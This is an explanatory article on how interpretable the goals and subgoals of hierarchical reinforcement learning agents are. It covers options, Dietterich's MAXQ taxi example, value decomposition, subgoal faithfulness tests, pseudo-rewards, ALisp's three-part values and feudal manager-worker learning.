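# Interpretability of goals and subgoals in hierarchical reinforcement learning agents

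## What hierarchical agents are and what it means to interpret them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the agent learns a long task on two or more levels. An upper level picks a subgoal, such as a doorway to reach or an object to grasp, and a lower level works out the movements that achieve it over the next several steps. Unlike an ordinary agent, which produces only movements, a hierarchical agent also produces subgoals that a person can look at. The question is how much this helps the person understand the agent.

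Making a cup of tea involves boiling water, which involves filling the kettle, which involves walking to the sink and turning the tap, and so on down to the muscles of the hand. Someone at the kitchen door sees a person cross the room. If the watcher then hears "she's filling the kettle", they can predict the next half minute fairly well, tell a slip from a plan (walking past the sink to the fridge would now look odd), and know roughly when she will finish.

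But the watcher still doesn't know whether the water is for tea or pasta, or which cupboard she will open next. If the watcher had heard "she's making tea" instead, the next ten minutes would be easier to predict, but the next three seconds would be harder. This all assumes that the remark is true and she really is crossing the room to fill the kettle.

### States, actions and values

At each step, an agent observes the state of the world, *s*, and chooses an action, *a*. The world then moves to a new state, *s′*, and the agent receives a numerical reward, *r*. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance. The standard model of this loop, the Markov decision process, assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

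The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps later counts as about 0.35.

Two functions keep track of how good things look. V(s) is the expected sum of discounted future rewards when the agent starts in state *s* and follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent first takes action *a* and follows the policy from then on. An agent that knows Q for the best possible policy needs nothing else, since it can always take the action with the highest number. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates those numbers from experience. After every step it makes this correction:

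Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The step size α sets how much of this difference each update corrects.

Suppose a corridor is ten moves long, the last move earns a reward of 1, all estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5. On the first run, only the estimate for the last move changes, to 0.5. On the second run, the estimate for the move before it rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.23. Each run carries the effect of the reward back by one more move, so the agent needs ten runs before the estimate for its first move changes.

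Q-values give a reason for an agent's choice, which is that the chosen action had the highest value. But each Q-value summarizes the whole expected future in a single number, so a person can't tell from a value of 0.23 where the agent is going.

### Choices that last several steps

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) extended this model to courses of action that take time, which they named options. An option has a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In their example, an option for opening a door may start only where there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops once the door is open. A single movement counts as an option that lasts one step.

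An upper policy can then choose among options just as an ordinary policy chooses among actions. If the agent runs every option to its end before choosing again, the upper level faces a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem whose actions take varying amounts of time. The learning rule barely changes:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ maxₒ′ Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here *o* is the option, *k* is the number of steps it lasted, *r* is the discounted sum of the rewards received during those steps, and *s′* is the state in which it stopped. The discount factor is now raised to the power *k* because the agent makes its next choice *k* steps later. In the corridor, an option that walks to the far end gets credit for the reward after one run.

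Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent could move one cell at a time, with a one-in-three chance of going in a wrong direction, or use ready-made options that walked it from anywhere in a room to one of that room's two exits. They first put the goal in a hallway and computed values by repeated sweeps over the grid. Accurate values spread outward by only one cell per sweep with single moves, but covered the whole grid after two sweeps with the hallway options. When the agent learned from experience, the options brought it to the goal much faster even on its first attempt. When the goal was in the middle of a room, however, an agent with only hallway options did worse in the long run than agents that could make single moves, because it could reach the goal only by chance while walking between exits.

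According to a footnote in that paper, the option for picking up an object and the option for putting one down may call for different actions in the same intermediate state. So an observer who sees the full state of the world and knows how every option behaves still can't predict the agent's next action without knowing which option is running. This is a formal version of the kettle example, and it is probably the best argument for showing people an agent's subgoals. The information a lower level has about why it is running, beyond the state of the world, is called context, and the observer needs it too.

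How far ahead an observer can predict an agent's behavior from its current subgoal depends on whether the agent sticks to its choices. Sticking to them often lowers its reward. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) built a small grid world where the agent loses one point per step and calculated the expected total scores exactly. An upper policy that was trained to finish each subtask, and still had to when tested, scored −12. The same policy scored −11 when it could choose a new subtask at every step, and a policy trained with that freedom scored −8. But commitment also makes a subgoal informative about the future. If the agent may drop "reach the door" after one step, an observer who reads that subgoal knows what the agent is pursuing now but less about where it will be in ten steps.

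Options need not each have a policy of their own. A goal-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes the subgoal *g* as an additional input, so that the same network walks to the window or to the door depending on what it receives. A two-level agent of this kind has a manager, which sets the subgoals, and a worker, which acts on them:

manager: g ∼ μ(g | s)    worker: a ∼ π(a | s, g)

The sign ∼ means that each level samples its choice from a probability distribution, which depends on the state for the manager and on both the state and the subgoal for the worker. The manager learns to maximize the task reward. The worker often receives an intrinsic reward, built into the agent's design, for getting close to the subgoal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the typical form, −‖f(s′) − g‖, the negative distance between the state the worker has reached and the subgoal. The function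 *f* expresses states in the same terms as the subgoals, which may be waypoints on a map in navigation or the position and orientation of an object in robotic handling. Training both levels at the same time is a separate problem, because each has to learn while the other is changing.

The form of *g* strongly affects how easily a person can interpret it. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, lists the forms in use: a bare index (such as "option 3"), a point in a continuous space that the agent has learned, a goal the agent should bring about, or a piece of program code or natural language. The worker may do equally well with any of them, but a person can learn what "option 3" means only by watching what happens whenever it runs.

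### Why researchers build hierarchies

Klissarov and colleagues give three main reasons for using hierarchy, none of which is about making agents easier for people to understand. The first is exploration: an agent that commits to walking to the next room sees more of its environment than one that moves at random from cell to cell. The second is credit assignment, which means working out which decisions led to a reward that came much later. The third is reuse, or transfer, since an agent that learns to open doors in one building doesn't have to learn it again in the next. But dividing the task badly can slow learning or rule out the best behaviour. For example, a fixed door-opening skill doesn't help with a door that sticks and has to be pushed and jiggled.

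Of the three benefits, better exploration may account for most of the gain. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, found this when they tested the benefits separately on walking, navigation and object-handling tasks. Simpler exploration methods without a hierarchy performed competitively. If a hierarchy helps mainly by improving exploration during training, a high score is no evidence that its subgoals divide the task in a way a person would recognise.

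Researchers usually present interpretability as a secondary benefit of hierarchical reinforcement learning (HRL). Klissarov and colleagues do so in their overview, where they write that "not all HRL algorithms produce interpretable behaviour" but that those which do can help people follow an agent's decisions. Their example is a robot in a building. An onlooker would learn little from the forces at its joints, but would easily understand "reach the stairs" and then "descend to the first floor", and could correct the robot at that level. The overview rates fifteen families of methods on their contributions to credit assignment, exploration and transfer, but not to interpretability. Luo, one of the overview's co-authors, writes in the lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that abstract representations are "(sometimes)" easier for humans to understand, and then warns against over-abstraction.

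The limited evidence in the overview is mixed. It credits the option-critic, a method that learns options directly from the task's reward, with interpretability that "naturally emerges", because the learned options in some experiments tended to stop at bottlenecks such as doorways. But it also describes two ways the method can fail. Options may shrink until each lasts a single step, in which case an observer can infer almost nothing about the future from the current option. Or one option may run from start to finish, in which case the observer learns nothing from the current option because it never changes.

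Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about agents that find their own options in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*. They observe that such options often overlap or blur into one another, and that the manager remains opaque in any case, because the hierarchy shows which skill is active but not why the manager chose it. In one of their test games, the player steers a submarine that must shoot enemies and come up for oxygen. Someone who sees that the "surface" skill is running can't tell from that whether low oxygen or something else triggered it.

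People can sometimes make sense of learned subgoals by examining them closely. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) illustrates what a worker would ideally do under different subgoals in a task about spreading influence through a network. One subgoal directs the worker to the best-connected hubs, and another to a tight local cluster of smaller nodes. A person can name these strategies afterwards, but the paper acknowledges that the subgoals are still learned abstractions, not a human-written vocabulary.

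### Explanations, interpretability and three tests

People often use "explanation" and "interpretability" interchangeably, but Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, use dictionary definitions to distinguish them. To explain something is to give a reason for it, while to interpret it is also to put it in a form that somebody can understand. Their definition of interpretability covers producing explanations, presenting them so that non-experts understand them and, ultimately, enabling those people to predict what the model will do.

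An explanation is an artifact that gives reasons for an agent's behavior, and interpretability is how well that artifact lets a person predict the agent. An explanation does not guarantee interpretability. For example, a complete table of Q-values explains every choice a small agent makes, but if the table has a million rows, it doesn't help anyone predict the agent's route.

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classifies hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", alongside rules and decision trees, but notes that researchers first developed them for performance and generalisation. Of the 20 hierarchical works in that group, 12 focus on interpretability. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), writing about language-processing systems in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that inherent interpretability is only a claim until somebody has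 checked it. For subgoals, this check has three parts.

The easiest test of interpretability for a subgoal to pass is whether people can read it. They can read a position on a map, a picture or a phrase, but not a list of several hundred numbers, unless someone finds a way to translate it. Looking at the agent's output is often enough to tell.

A subgoal explains behaviour faithfully if it drives the behaviour in the way it appears to, so that changing the subgoal changes the behaviour accordingly. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly distinguish how convincing an explanation is to people from how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They warn that a convincing but inaccurate explanation may be the worst kind, and give the example of a judge who relies on one when assessing whether a defendant will reoffend. People can't judge faithfulness just by looking at an explanation, because they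 would already have to understand the model. But a worker takes its subgoal as an input, so an experimenter can test faithfulness by overwriting the subgoal and observing whether the behaviour changes as expected.

A subgoal can be easy to read without affecting what the agent does. For example, a cleaning robot might have a screen that shows its current subgoal, either "kitchen" or "hall". In training, the manager always chose the kitchen when the battery was full and the hall when it was low. The worker also senses the battery, and it learned to choose where to drive from the charge and ignore the subgoal. When the screen reads "kitchen", the robot drives to the kitchen, so everyone in the house believes the screen. But when an engineer sets the subgoal to "hall" while the battery is full, the robot still drives to the kitchen.

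Real cases will rarely be this clear. A worker might follow the overwritten subgoal nine times in ten, or in some rooms but not others. Jacovi and Goldberg think hardly any explanation will ever be strictly faithful, and they want to measure how faithful an explanation is instead. Measuring by degree seems right for subgoals too.

We need a separate test of whether seeing the subgoals helps people, because an explanation can be useful without being faithful. As long as the robot's battery and subgoal change together, the family predicts the robot correctly from a screen that has no influence on it. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a similar case, in which a system highlights sensible-looking words when its answer is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. A faithful subgoal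 can also be useless if it changes too fast to follow or if anyone can already see where the robot is heading. Only an experiment in which some people see the subgoals and others don't can show whether they help. Puiutta and Veith concluded in 2020 that work on explaining these agents often left out the human side.

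## How the taxi agent values every subtask

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) demonstrates a method called MAXQ on an early hierarchical agent that drives a taxi around a grid. The agent is small enough for a person to check its reasons by hand. The programmer divides the task into named subtasks, and the agent learns a separate set of values for each one. These values add up to the value of the whole task, so a person can see how much of the expected reward comes from each subtask.

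### The taxi and its subtasks

The grid has 5 by 5 squares and some walls. Four of the squares are stops, named Red, Green, Blue and Yellow. In each run, a passenger waits at a random stop and wants to go to a random stop, which may be the same one. The agent has six actions: it can move one square north, south, east or west, pick the passenger up, or put the passenger down. It loses 1 point for every action and earns 20 for a delivery. It gets a penalty of 10 for trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

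A state consists of the taxi's square, the passenger's position and the destination. With 25 squares, 5 passenger positions (the four stops and the inside of the taxi) and 4 destinations, there are 500 states. An ordinary Q-learning agent, which Dietterich calls "flat", needs one number for each of the six actions in each state, or 3,000 in all.

Dietterich divided the job into four subtasks:

- Root is the whole job. It chooses between Get and Put.
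- Get ends when the passenger is in the taxi. It chooses between Navigate and the Pickup action.
- Put ends when the passenger is at the destination. It chooses between Navigate and the Putdown action.
- Navigate(t) ends when the taxi is at stop *t*. It chooses among the four moves.

For each subtask, the programmer specifies when it ends and which actions it may use. Once a subtask has started, it normally runs until its end condition holds, so each one is an option in the sense of Sutton and colleagues, except that the agent has to learn its policy. Limiting the actions also rules out some pointless behaviour from the start. For example, a taxi running Navigate can't try to pick anyone up. This is why the MAXQ agents in Dietterich's experiments scored better than the flat agent early in training.

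### Splitting one value into two

Suppose subtask *i* is running in state *s* and chooses the child *a*, which may be a single action or another subtask. The child runs for *N* steps and ends in state *s′*. Subtask *i* then continues from *s′* until it ends.

The rewards along the way fall into two groups. The first *N* rewards arrive while the child is running, and their expected sum is V(a, s). The later ones arrive while *i* is finishing, and their expected sum is the completion function:

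C(i, s, a) = Σ P(s′, N | s, a) γᴺ V(i, s′)

The sum runs over every state in which the child might end and every number of steps it might take, and it weights each case by its probability. The value of choosing *a* is therefore

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(i, s) is narrower than an ordinary agent's value function because it counts reward only until subtask *i* ends. The value of Navigate(R), where R stands for Red, covers only the drive to Red.

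If *a* is a single action, V(a, s) is the reward the agent expects from that action. If *a* is a subtask, V(a, s) is the Q-value of that subtask's best choice, which splits into two parts in the same way, and so on down to a single action. So the agent needs to store only the C-values of the subtasks and the V-values of the six actions, and can work out everything else by adding.

Dietterich's basic learning algorithm, MAXQ-0, follows the same structure. To run a subtask, the agent chooses a child, runs it to its end, counts the steps and observes where it has ended up. It then makes this correction:

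C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ V(i, s′)

For a single action, the correction is V(a, s) ← (1 − α) V(a, s) + α r. Rewards from the world enter the calculation only here. The agent works out V(i, s′) from the stored numbers by comparing the choices open to the subtask at every level below, and doesn't store the result.

Suppose the estimate of C(Root, s, Get) starts at 0 and α is 0.5. The agent runs Get and expects to earn another 12 points from the state where Get ends. The estimate rises to 6, then to 9 after a second run and 10.5 after a third. The points lost while running Get don't affect this estimate, because they belong to V(Get, s). The agent learns all the subtasks at the same time, so Root's early estimates are based on a poor policy for Get, and they improve as that policy does.

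### Where the ten points come from

In Dietterich's worked example, the taxi is one square south of Red. The passenger is waiting at Red and wants to go to Blue. The best plan takes ten actions: one move to Red, a pickup, seven moves to Blue and a putdown. These actions lose 10 points and the delivery earns 20, so the state's value is 10.

The MAXQ agent gets the same answer by adding four stored numbers:

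V(Root, s) = V(North, s) + C(Navigate(R), s, North) + C(Get, s, Navigate(R)) + C(Root, s, Get)

10 = −1 + 0 − 1 + 12

| Stored number | Value | Question | Answer in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(North, s) | −1 | What does the move north cost? | One point, like any action |
| C(Navigate(R), s, North) | 0 | After that move, what will the rest of the drive to Red cost? | Nothing, because the taxi is there |
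| C(Get, s, Navigate(R)) | −1 | Once the taxi is at Red, what will it cost to finish getting the passenger? | One pickup |
| C(Root, s, Get) | 12 | With the passenger on board, what will the rest of the job bring? | 20 points, less seven moves and a putdown |

Adding the numbers in order gives the value of each larger task. The first two add up to −1, the value of Navigate(R). Adding the third gives −2, the value of Get, and adding the fourth gives 10, the value of the whole job.

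A fully trained flat agent would store 10 for moving north in this state. If Blue were three squares closer to Red, it would store 13, and a person could not tell from that number what had changed. In the MAXQ agent, only the last of the four numbers would change, from 12 to 15. A person comparing the two cases could see that the approach and the pickup were the same and that the delivery would earn more reward.

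The split is a limited explanation because the 12 covers eight actions and shows no more about them than any Q-value would. C averages over all the ways a child might end, so it doesn't show where the taxi will be when Get ends or how long Get will take. A person knows that the taxi will be at Red with a passenger on board only because they know what Get is supposed to do. The four numbers show what each part of the job is worth, but the only way to see the route is to run the policy.

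### The stack as a chain of reasons

The taxi agent gives a lower level its context through parameters and a stack. For example, Navigate(t) has the parameter *t*, which Get sets to the stop where the passenger is waiting and Put sets to the destination. The stack is a list of the subtasks currently running.

At each step the agent looks at the newest entry on the stack. If the entry is a subtask, its policy chooses a child, and the agent adds the child to the stack. The agent repeats this until the newest entry is a single action, which the taxi carries out. The agent then removes the action, followed by subtasks, newest first, until it reaches one that hasn't ended.

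In the worked example, the stack is Root, Get, Navigate(R), North. Read backwards, it gives the reasons for the taxi's current move. The taxi is moving north to reach Red, it is going to Red to get the passenger, and it is getting the passenger because that is the first half of the job. The stack also helps predict what the taxi will do next. Get will still be on the stack when Navigate(R) ends, so the next step should be a pickup.

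Navigate's own values contain much less information. The compact version of the agent has 400 of them, one for each combination of four moves, 25 squares and four targets. The taxi uses the same values whether it is going to Red to pick up a passenger or to drop one off. Inspecting them can therefore reveal how the taxi drives to Red, but only the stack records why it is going there.

We can test whether the stack is a faithful explanation by working out what would happen if an engineer changed an entry, and the execution rules are simple enough to do this. Suppose the taxi is driving to Red to get the passenger, and the engineer changes Navigate(R) to Navigate(B), where B is Blue. The taxi will drive to Blue, so the target of Navigate passes the test. Get is still running when the taxi arrives, so the taxi will then turn round and go to Red.

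Changing Get to Put, by contrast, doesn't change what the taxi does. Navigate(R) is still the newest subtask, so the taxi drives to Red as before. Put can't run while the passenger is outside the taxi, so the agent removes it from the stack as soon as Navigate ends. Root then selects Get because a passenger is waiting, and Get selects Pickup. The entry "Get" was easy to read and correct, but in this world the passenger's position already determines whether pickup or delivery comes next. Entries on the same stack can therefore differ in how much they affect the agent's behavior.

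### When the agent stops committing

As in Liu and Jing's grid world, finishing every subtask can lower the agent's reward. Dietterich tested this in a "fickle taxi" world, where each move has a 20 per cent chance of going off to one side. Once the taxi has picked up the passenger and driven one square, there is also a 30 per cent chance that the passenger changes destination. An agent committed to Navigate(B) goes on to Blue even if the passenger now wants to go elsewhere. Someone who can see the stack will correctly predict this detour, which could not be predicted from the passenger's new request alone.

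To remedy this, Dietterich let the agent choose again from Root after every step, which he called hierarchical greedy execution. The agent can't learn this way from the beginning, because the upper levels must learn from subtasks that run to their end. So he started with a limit of 500 steps per subtask and cut it by 10 after each run until it reached 1. The resulting agent performed as well as the best possible policy in the fickle taxi world, which the committed agent couldn't do.

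With this change, the agent may never reach the subgoals on its stack. This happened in another of Dietterich's test worlds, a 10-by-10 maze designed by Leslie Kaelbling, where each subtask is a trip to a landmark. An agent that can choose a new subtask after every step heads for one landmark, switches to another as it gets closer, and reaches few of them.

The values also become misleading, because they still describe the trip the agent would make if it finished every subtask. Dietterich gives an example from the maze using Kaelbling's original method, which splits the length of a trip in the same way as MAXQ. The trip from one state takes 4 moves to the first landmark, 12 from there to the landmark nearest the goal, and 2 to the goal, a total of 18. The shortest path is 10 moves. An agent that takes shortcuts will need fewer than 18 moves, so a person who reads those three numbers as a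 plan will expect a longer trip than the agent makes.

### Two doors

The taxi's subtasks combine well because each has only one sensible way to end. Navigate(R), for instance, always ends at Red. Dietterich also built a small example in which a subtask can end in two places, and there the agent performs each subtask properly but not the overall task.

A robot starts in the left of two rooms, which are connected by two doors, and has to reach a goal in the right room. It can move north, south or east, and each move gives a reward of −1. The Exit subtask ends when the robot has left the left room by either door, and the GotoGoal subtask ends when it reaches the goal. Once the robot has left the room, the value from that point is −2 if it used the upper door, because the goal is two moves away, and −6 if it used the lower door.

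Suppose the robot is three moves from the lower door and five from the upper one:

| | Lower door | Upper door |
|---|---|---|
| Reward until Exit ends | −3 | −5 |
| Reward from the door to the goal | −6 | −2 |
| Total | −9 | −7 |

Exit learns from the first row only, so the robot leaves by the lower door and loses two points overall. Further training will not change this, because the policy is already optimal for the reward defined for Exit.

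Dietterich distinguishes two standards of optimality. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given its children's policies. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the same hierarchy earns more total reward. MAXQ learns a recursively optimal policy, and Dietterich proved that it does so with probability 1 if the agent keeps exploring, gradually settles on its best choices, and breaks ties by a fixed rule. If the two doors are equally close, Exit's values are equal, and an arbitrary order of preference among the actions decides which way the robot goes, even though the choice may matter a great deal for the parent task.

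Neither standard guarantees the best behaviour overall, since the programmer's hierarchy may have ruled that out already.

Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it makes subtasks independent of their context. The policy for Exit doesn't depend on where the goal is, so it still works when the goal moves, though how well may vary. It is also easy to inspect, because a person can check that the robot takes the shortest way out from every square without knowing anything about the other room. But they can't tell from this check whether taking the shortest way out is a good idea.

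An agent with context-free subtasks is easier to predict from its current subtask than from its final goal. Someone who knows only that the robot is running Exit will correctly expect it to use the nearest door, but someone who knows only its final goal and assumes it acts sensibly will wrongly expect it to use the upper door.

A programmer can restore some of the context. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010), which uses MAXQ to control a simulated vehicle, points out that a programmer can make the relevant features of the state into parameters of a subtask. If Exit took the goal's position as a parameter, the agent could learn a different way out for each position. It would then have to learn a separate set of values for each position, and a person would have to check a separate policy for each.

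### Repairing a subtask with pseudo-rewards

Another way to fix the two-door problem is to change the reward Exit learns from. In MAXQ, the programmer can attach a pseudo-reward, a form of intrinsic reward, to each state in which a subtask may end. If the pseudo-reward is −2 at the upper door and −6 at the lower one, Exit's total is −7 through the upper door and −9 through the lower, so the robot uses the upper door. The recursively optimal policy is then also hierarchically optimal.

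But −2 and −6 are the values of the rest of the task, which the agent was supposed to find out. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts from guesses, solves the task, replaces the guesses with the values it has found, and repeats. It converges on the right answer, but solving the task repeatedly can take as long as learning it without a hierarchy. In practice Dietterich used a much cruder scheme, which gave a pseudo-reward of 0 for ending a subtask in a goal state and a large penalty, such as −100, for ending it anywhere else. This teaches the agent to complete a subtask, but it doesn't help the agent choose between two ways of completing it.

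Pseudo-rewards also complicate the explanation. If the agent mixed them with real rewards, Root's value would include points that the task never awards. Dietterich's full algorithm, MAXQ-Q, therefore keeps two completion functions for each subtask. According to *Hierarchical Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson and Gómez, 2016), the estimate that includes the pseudo-reward determines the subtask's policy, and the other goes to the parent as the reward for running the subtask.

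So the agent no longer makes each choice using the numbers that add up to the true value of the task. In the repaired two-door example, Exit passes a value of −5 to its parent. Someone who looks only at the true values can see that the robot takes five moves to leave a room it could have left in three, but not why. Explaining the choice requires the second set of numbers, which contain the programmer's judgement about the doors.

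Dietterich found that it was easy to get these definitions wrong. Suppose the robot can also move west, and the programmer decides, by analogy with Exit, that GotoGoal ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the right-hand room, and counts either as success. A door is closer than the goal from most squares in that room, so the robot learns to walk back out. Root then runs Exit, which brings it in again, and the robot goes back and forth forever.

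Each subtask in this loop satisfies its definition. The stack is readable but wrong, because a robot running "GotoGoal" is heading for the door. The agent learned to meet the subtask's end condition, which didn't match what the programmer meant by the name. Once someone notices the problem, it is easy to fix by counting only reaching the goal as success. Dietterich warns that such bugs can be hard to avoid in more complex tasks. In a larger maze that Ron Parr had used, the agent would have learned to leave a hallway by taking one step back into the room it came from, if Dietterich hadn't required it to come out somewhere else.

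### A third term for what comes afterwards

In *State Abstraction for Programmable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Andre and Russell (2002) wanted agents that meet the stricter standard, hierarchical optimality. They used ALisp, a version of the programming language Lisp in which the programmer can leave some choices open for the agent to learn. A taxi program might specify that the taxi should drive to a passenger, pick them up, drive to their destination and drop them off, but leave the agent to learn which passenger to serve and which way to turn.

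ALisp's value function has three parts. Marthi, Russell and Andre, in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition* (2006), write it as

Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e

Q_r is the reward the agent expects while it carries out its choice, and Q_c is the reward it expects from the end of that choice until the current subtask ends. These correspond to V(a, s) and C(i, s, a) in MAXQ. The new term, Q_e, is the reward the agent expects after the current subtask ends.

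For the robot between two doors, Q_r and Q_c add up to −3 for the lower door and −5 for the upper one, while Q_e is −6 for the lower door and −2 for the upper. With Q_e included, the totals are −9 and −7, so the robot uses the upper door. The three terms also explain this choice better than MAXQ's two, because they show that the robot takes a longer way out to get a shorter walk afterwards.

In Dietterich's taxi example, the value of moving north during Navigate(R) becomes −1 + 0 + 11. The 11 is the sum of −1 for the pickup and 12 for the delivery. MAXQ stores the same two numbers higher up in the hierarchy, but a MAXQ agent ignores them when it decides which way to drive. This does no harm in the basic taxi problem because, as Marthi and colleagues point out, Navigate can end in only one way, with the taxi at its target and everything else unchanged. Every route therefore has the same Q_e,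 and adding it doesn't change which route is best.

Q_e does matter when the agent chooses among passengers. Marthi and colleagues tested this in a 6-by-6 world with two passengers at a time, some of whom paid more than others. An agent that ignored Q_e did slightly worse than agents that included it, because it too readily accepted high-paying passengers going to remote places. It didn't count the drive back against the choice, since that came after the subtask had ended.

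The third term, Q_e, is hard to learn. Q_r and Q_c concern only what happens inside one subtask, but Q_e covers everything that happens later and may depend on almost any feature of the world. Marthi and colleagues note that the number of values to learn can grow exponentially with the number of such features. Q_e also makes it harder to reuse what the robot has learned. If the goal moves to the bottom of the right-hand room, the robot has to learn a new Q_e for every square on the left. A person can no longer check Exit on its own either, because whether the upper door is the right choice depends on what is behind it.

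Andre and Russell report that their agents could ignore many irrelevant features and still be hierarchically optimal. On two versions of the taxi task, the agents learned better policies faster and could transfer skills from one problem to another. Marthi and colleagues went further and removed the need to learn Q_e directly. In their method, the parent gives the child a value for each state in which the child might end, and the child combines these values with its estimates of how likely each ending is. In the two-door example, Exit would receive the instruction to leave the room along with two values, −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower.

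People can read this context because Exit's own values stay separate from the values of the doors, and either set can be inspected. The method works best when a subtask affects only a few of the things that matter later. Marthi and colleagues give the example of a taxi driver who owns shares. The stock market affects how well off she will be after the trip, but not which street she should take. If the taxi has a fuel gauge, however, different routes leave different amounts of fuel, so even Navigate has to take account of what comes next.

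### What each subtask can ignore

Splitting the value function into subtasks doesn't make it smaller. Without further simplification, the taxi agent would have to store 14,000 numbers, more than four times as many as the flat agent. The savings come from state abstraction, which means leaving out the features of the state that make no difference to a subtask. With these features removed, the MAXQ agent needs only 632 numbers. Dietterich's count breaks down as follows:

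| Values | Without abstraction | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the six actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Navigate's completion values | 8,000 | 400 |
| Get's completion values | 1,000 | 104 |
| Put's completion values | 1,000 | 104 |
| Root's completion values | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Dietterich gives five conditions under which it is safe to leave something out, and the taxi meets all of them. The passenger's position and destination don't affect the drive to a given stop, so Navigate's values can leave both out. Every move loses 1 point, wherever the taxi is, so one number is enough for each direction. Wherever the taxi starts, it is at the passenger's stop when Get ends, so Root's value for what follows Get depends only on the 16 combinations of stop and destination. The whole job ends when Put ends, so Root needs no value for what follows Put. Put can't run while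 the passenger is outside the taxi, so the agent needs no values for Put in those states.

The saving for Root only holds without discounting. With discounting, a delivery would be worth less after a long drive to the passenger than after a short one, so the taxi's starting square would matter again.

These omissions make the agent easier to understand. Navigate's policy can't depend on the passenger's destination, because the destination isn't one of its inputs. A person can be sure of that without running any tests, which is rarely possible with a large neural network that takes in the whole state. They also have only 632 numbers to inspect, and can ignore most of them when studying a particular subtask.

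A subtask can't value moves accurately if it leaves out a feature that affects its reward. Dietterich considers a taxi that uses a unit of fuel with each move and loses 20 points if it runs out. Navigate's reward depends on the fuel level even though Root decides whether to refuel, because the penalty comes during a move. Without the fuel level, Navigate's values can't predict whether a given move from a given square will lose 1 point or 21. Dietterich's solution is for the programmer to divide the reward, so that the ordinary penalty for each move counts towards Navigate and the penalty for running out of fuel counts towards Root. Someone looking for the reason the taxi refuelled would then find it in Root, where the decision was made.

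State abstraction also sped up learning. In the companion paper *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich compared agents with and without it in a noisy taxi world and in Kaelbling's maze. In both, the MAXQ agent learned more slowly than the flat agent without abstraction, but much faster with it. In the taxi world, the MAXQ agent with abstraction needed about 40,000 steps to reach the best policy its hierarchy allowed, and the flat agent needed about twice as many to reach the same score. The flat agent could then keep improving because no hierarchy restricted its policy.

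In some tasks, such as Parr's maze, nearly every feature of the state matters to every subtask. The MAXQ agent stored 52,043 values for the maze, while a flat agent needed fewer than 16,704. The MAXQ agent still learned about ten times faster, but a person inspecting it would have had more than three times as many numbers to read, so a hierarchy that speeds up learning doesn't necessarily make an agent simpler.

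### Who chose the names

Dietterich, rather than the taxi agent, divided the job into getting a passenger and delivering them. He also chose each subtask's end conditions, permitted actions and the features it could ignore. He expected some readers to be disappointed that MAXQ can't learn the hierarchy, and compared it with early belief networks, which represent uncertain knowledge as a graph. Engineers first drew the structure of those networks by hand, and methods for learning it from data came later. Dietterich hoped that hierarchical reinforcement learning would develop in the same way.

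The agent learned the numbers, such as the −1 for finishing Get after the drive to Red and the 12 for finishing the job, but the programmer chose the names that make those numbers meaningful to a person. If the programmer had called the subtasks A, B, C and D, the agent would have learned the same values and driven the same routes, and its stack would have read A, B, D(R), North.

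## How manager and worker networks learn from each other

The taxi agent's programmer decided what every subtask meant and when it ended. In a manager-worker agent, both levels learn, and both are usually neural networks. The worker trains only on the subgoals that the manager sets, and the manager learns a subgoal's value only from where the worker ends up.

### Two rules from feudal learning

In the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* described an agent that had to find a goal in a maze, controlled by a hierarchy modelled on a feudal estate. The maze was divided into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares. Each area had its own manager, which could give the level below one of five commands: move north, south, east or west into the next area, or search for the goal inside this one. Only the lowest level moved the agent.

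The hierarchy follows two rules. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its command, even if the command was a mistake. It gives no reward for a failed command, even if the agent reached the manager's own goal by accident. Under information hiding, each level receives its command but not the goal behind it, and the upper levels receive no information about how the lower ones carried out their commands.

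Reward hiding makes a worker easier to predict. A trained worker with the command "east" should go east even if the goal is to the west, because nothing else earns it a reward. Information hiding makes each level easier to inspect, since its policy can depend on only a few inputs. But it also means that an observer can't tell from the lowest command why the agent is going east. They need the commands at the levels above, just as they needed the taxi's stack.

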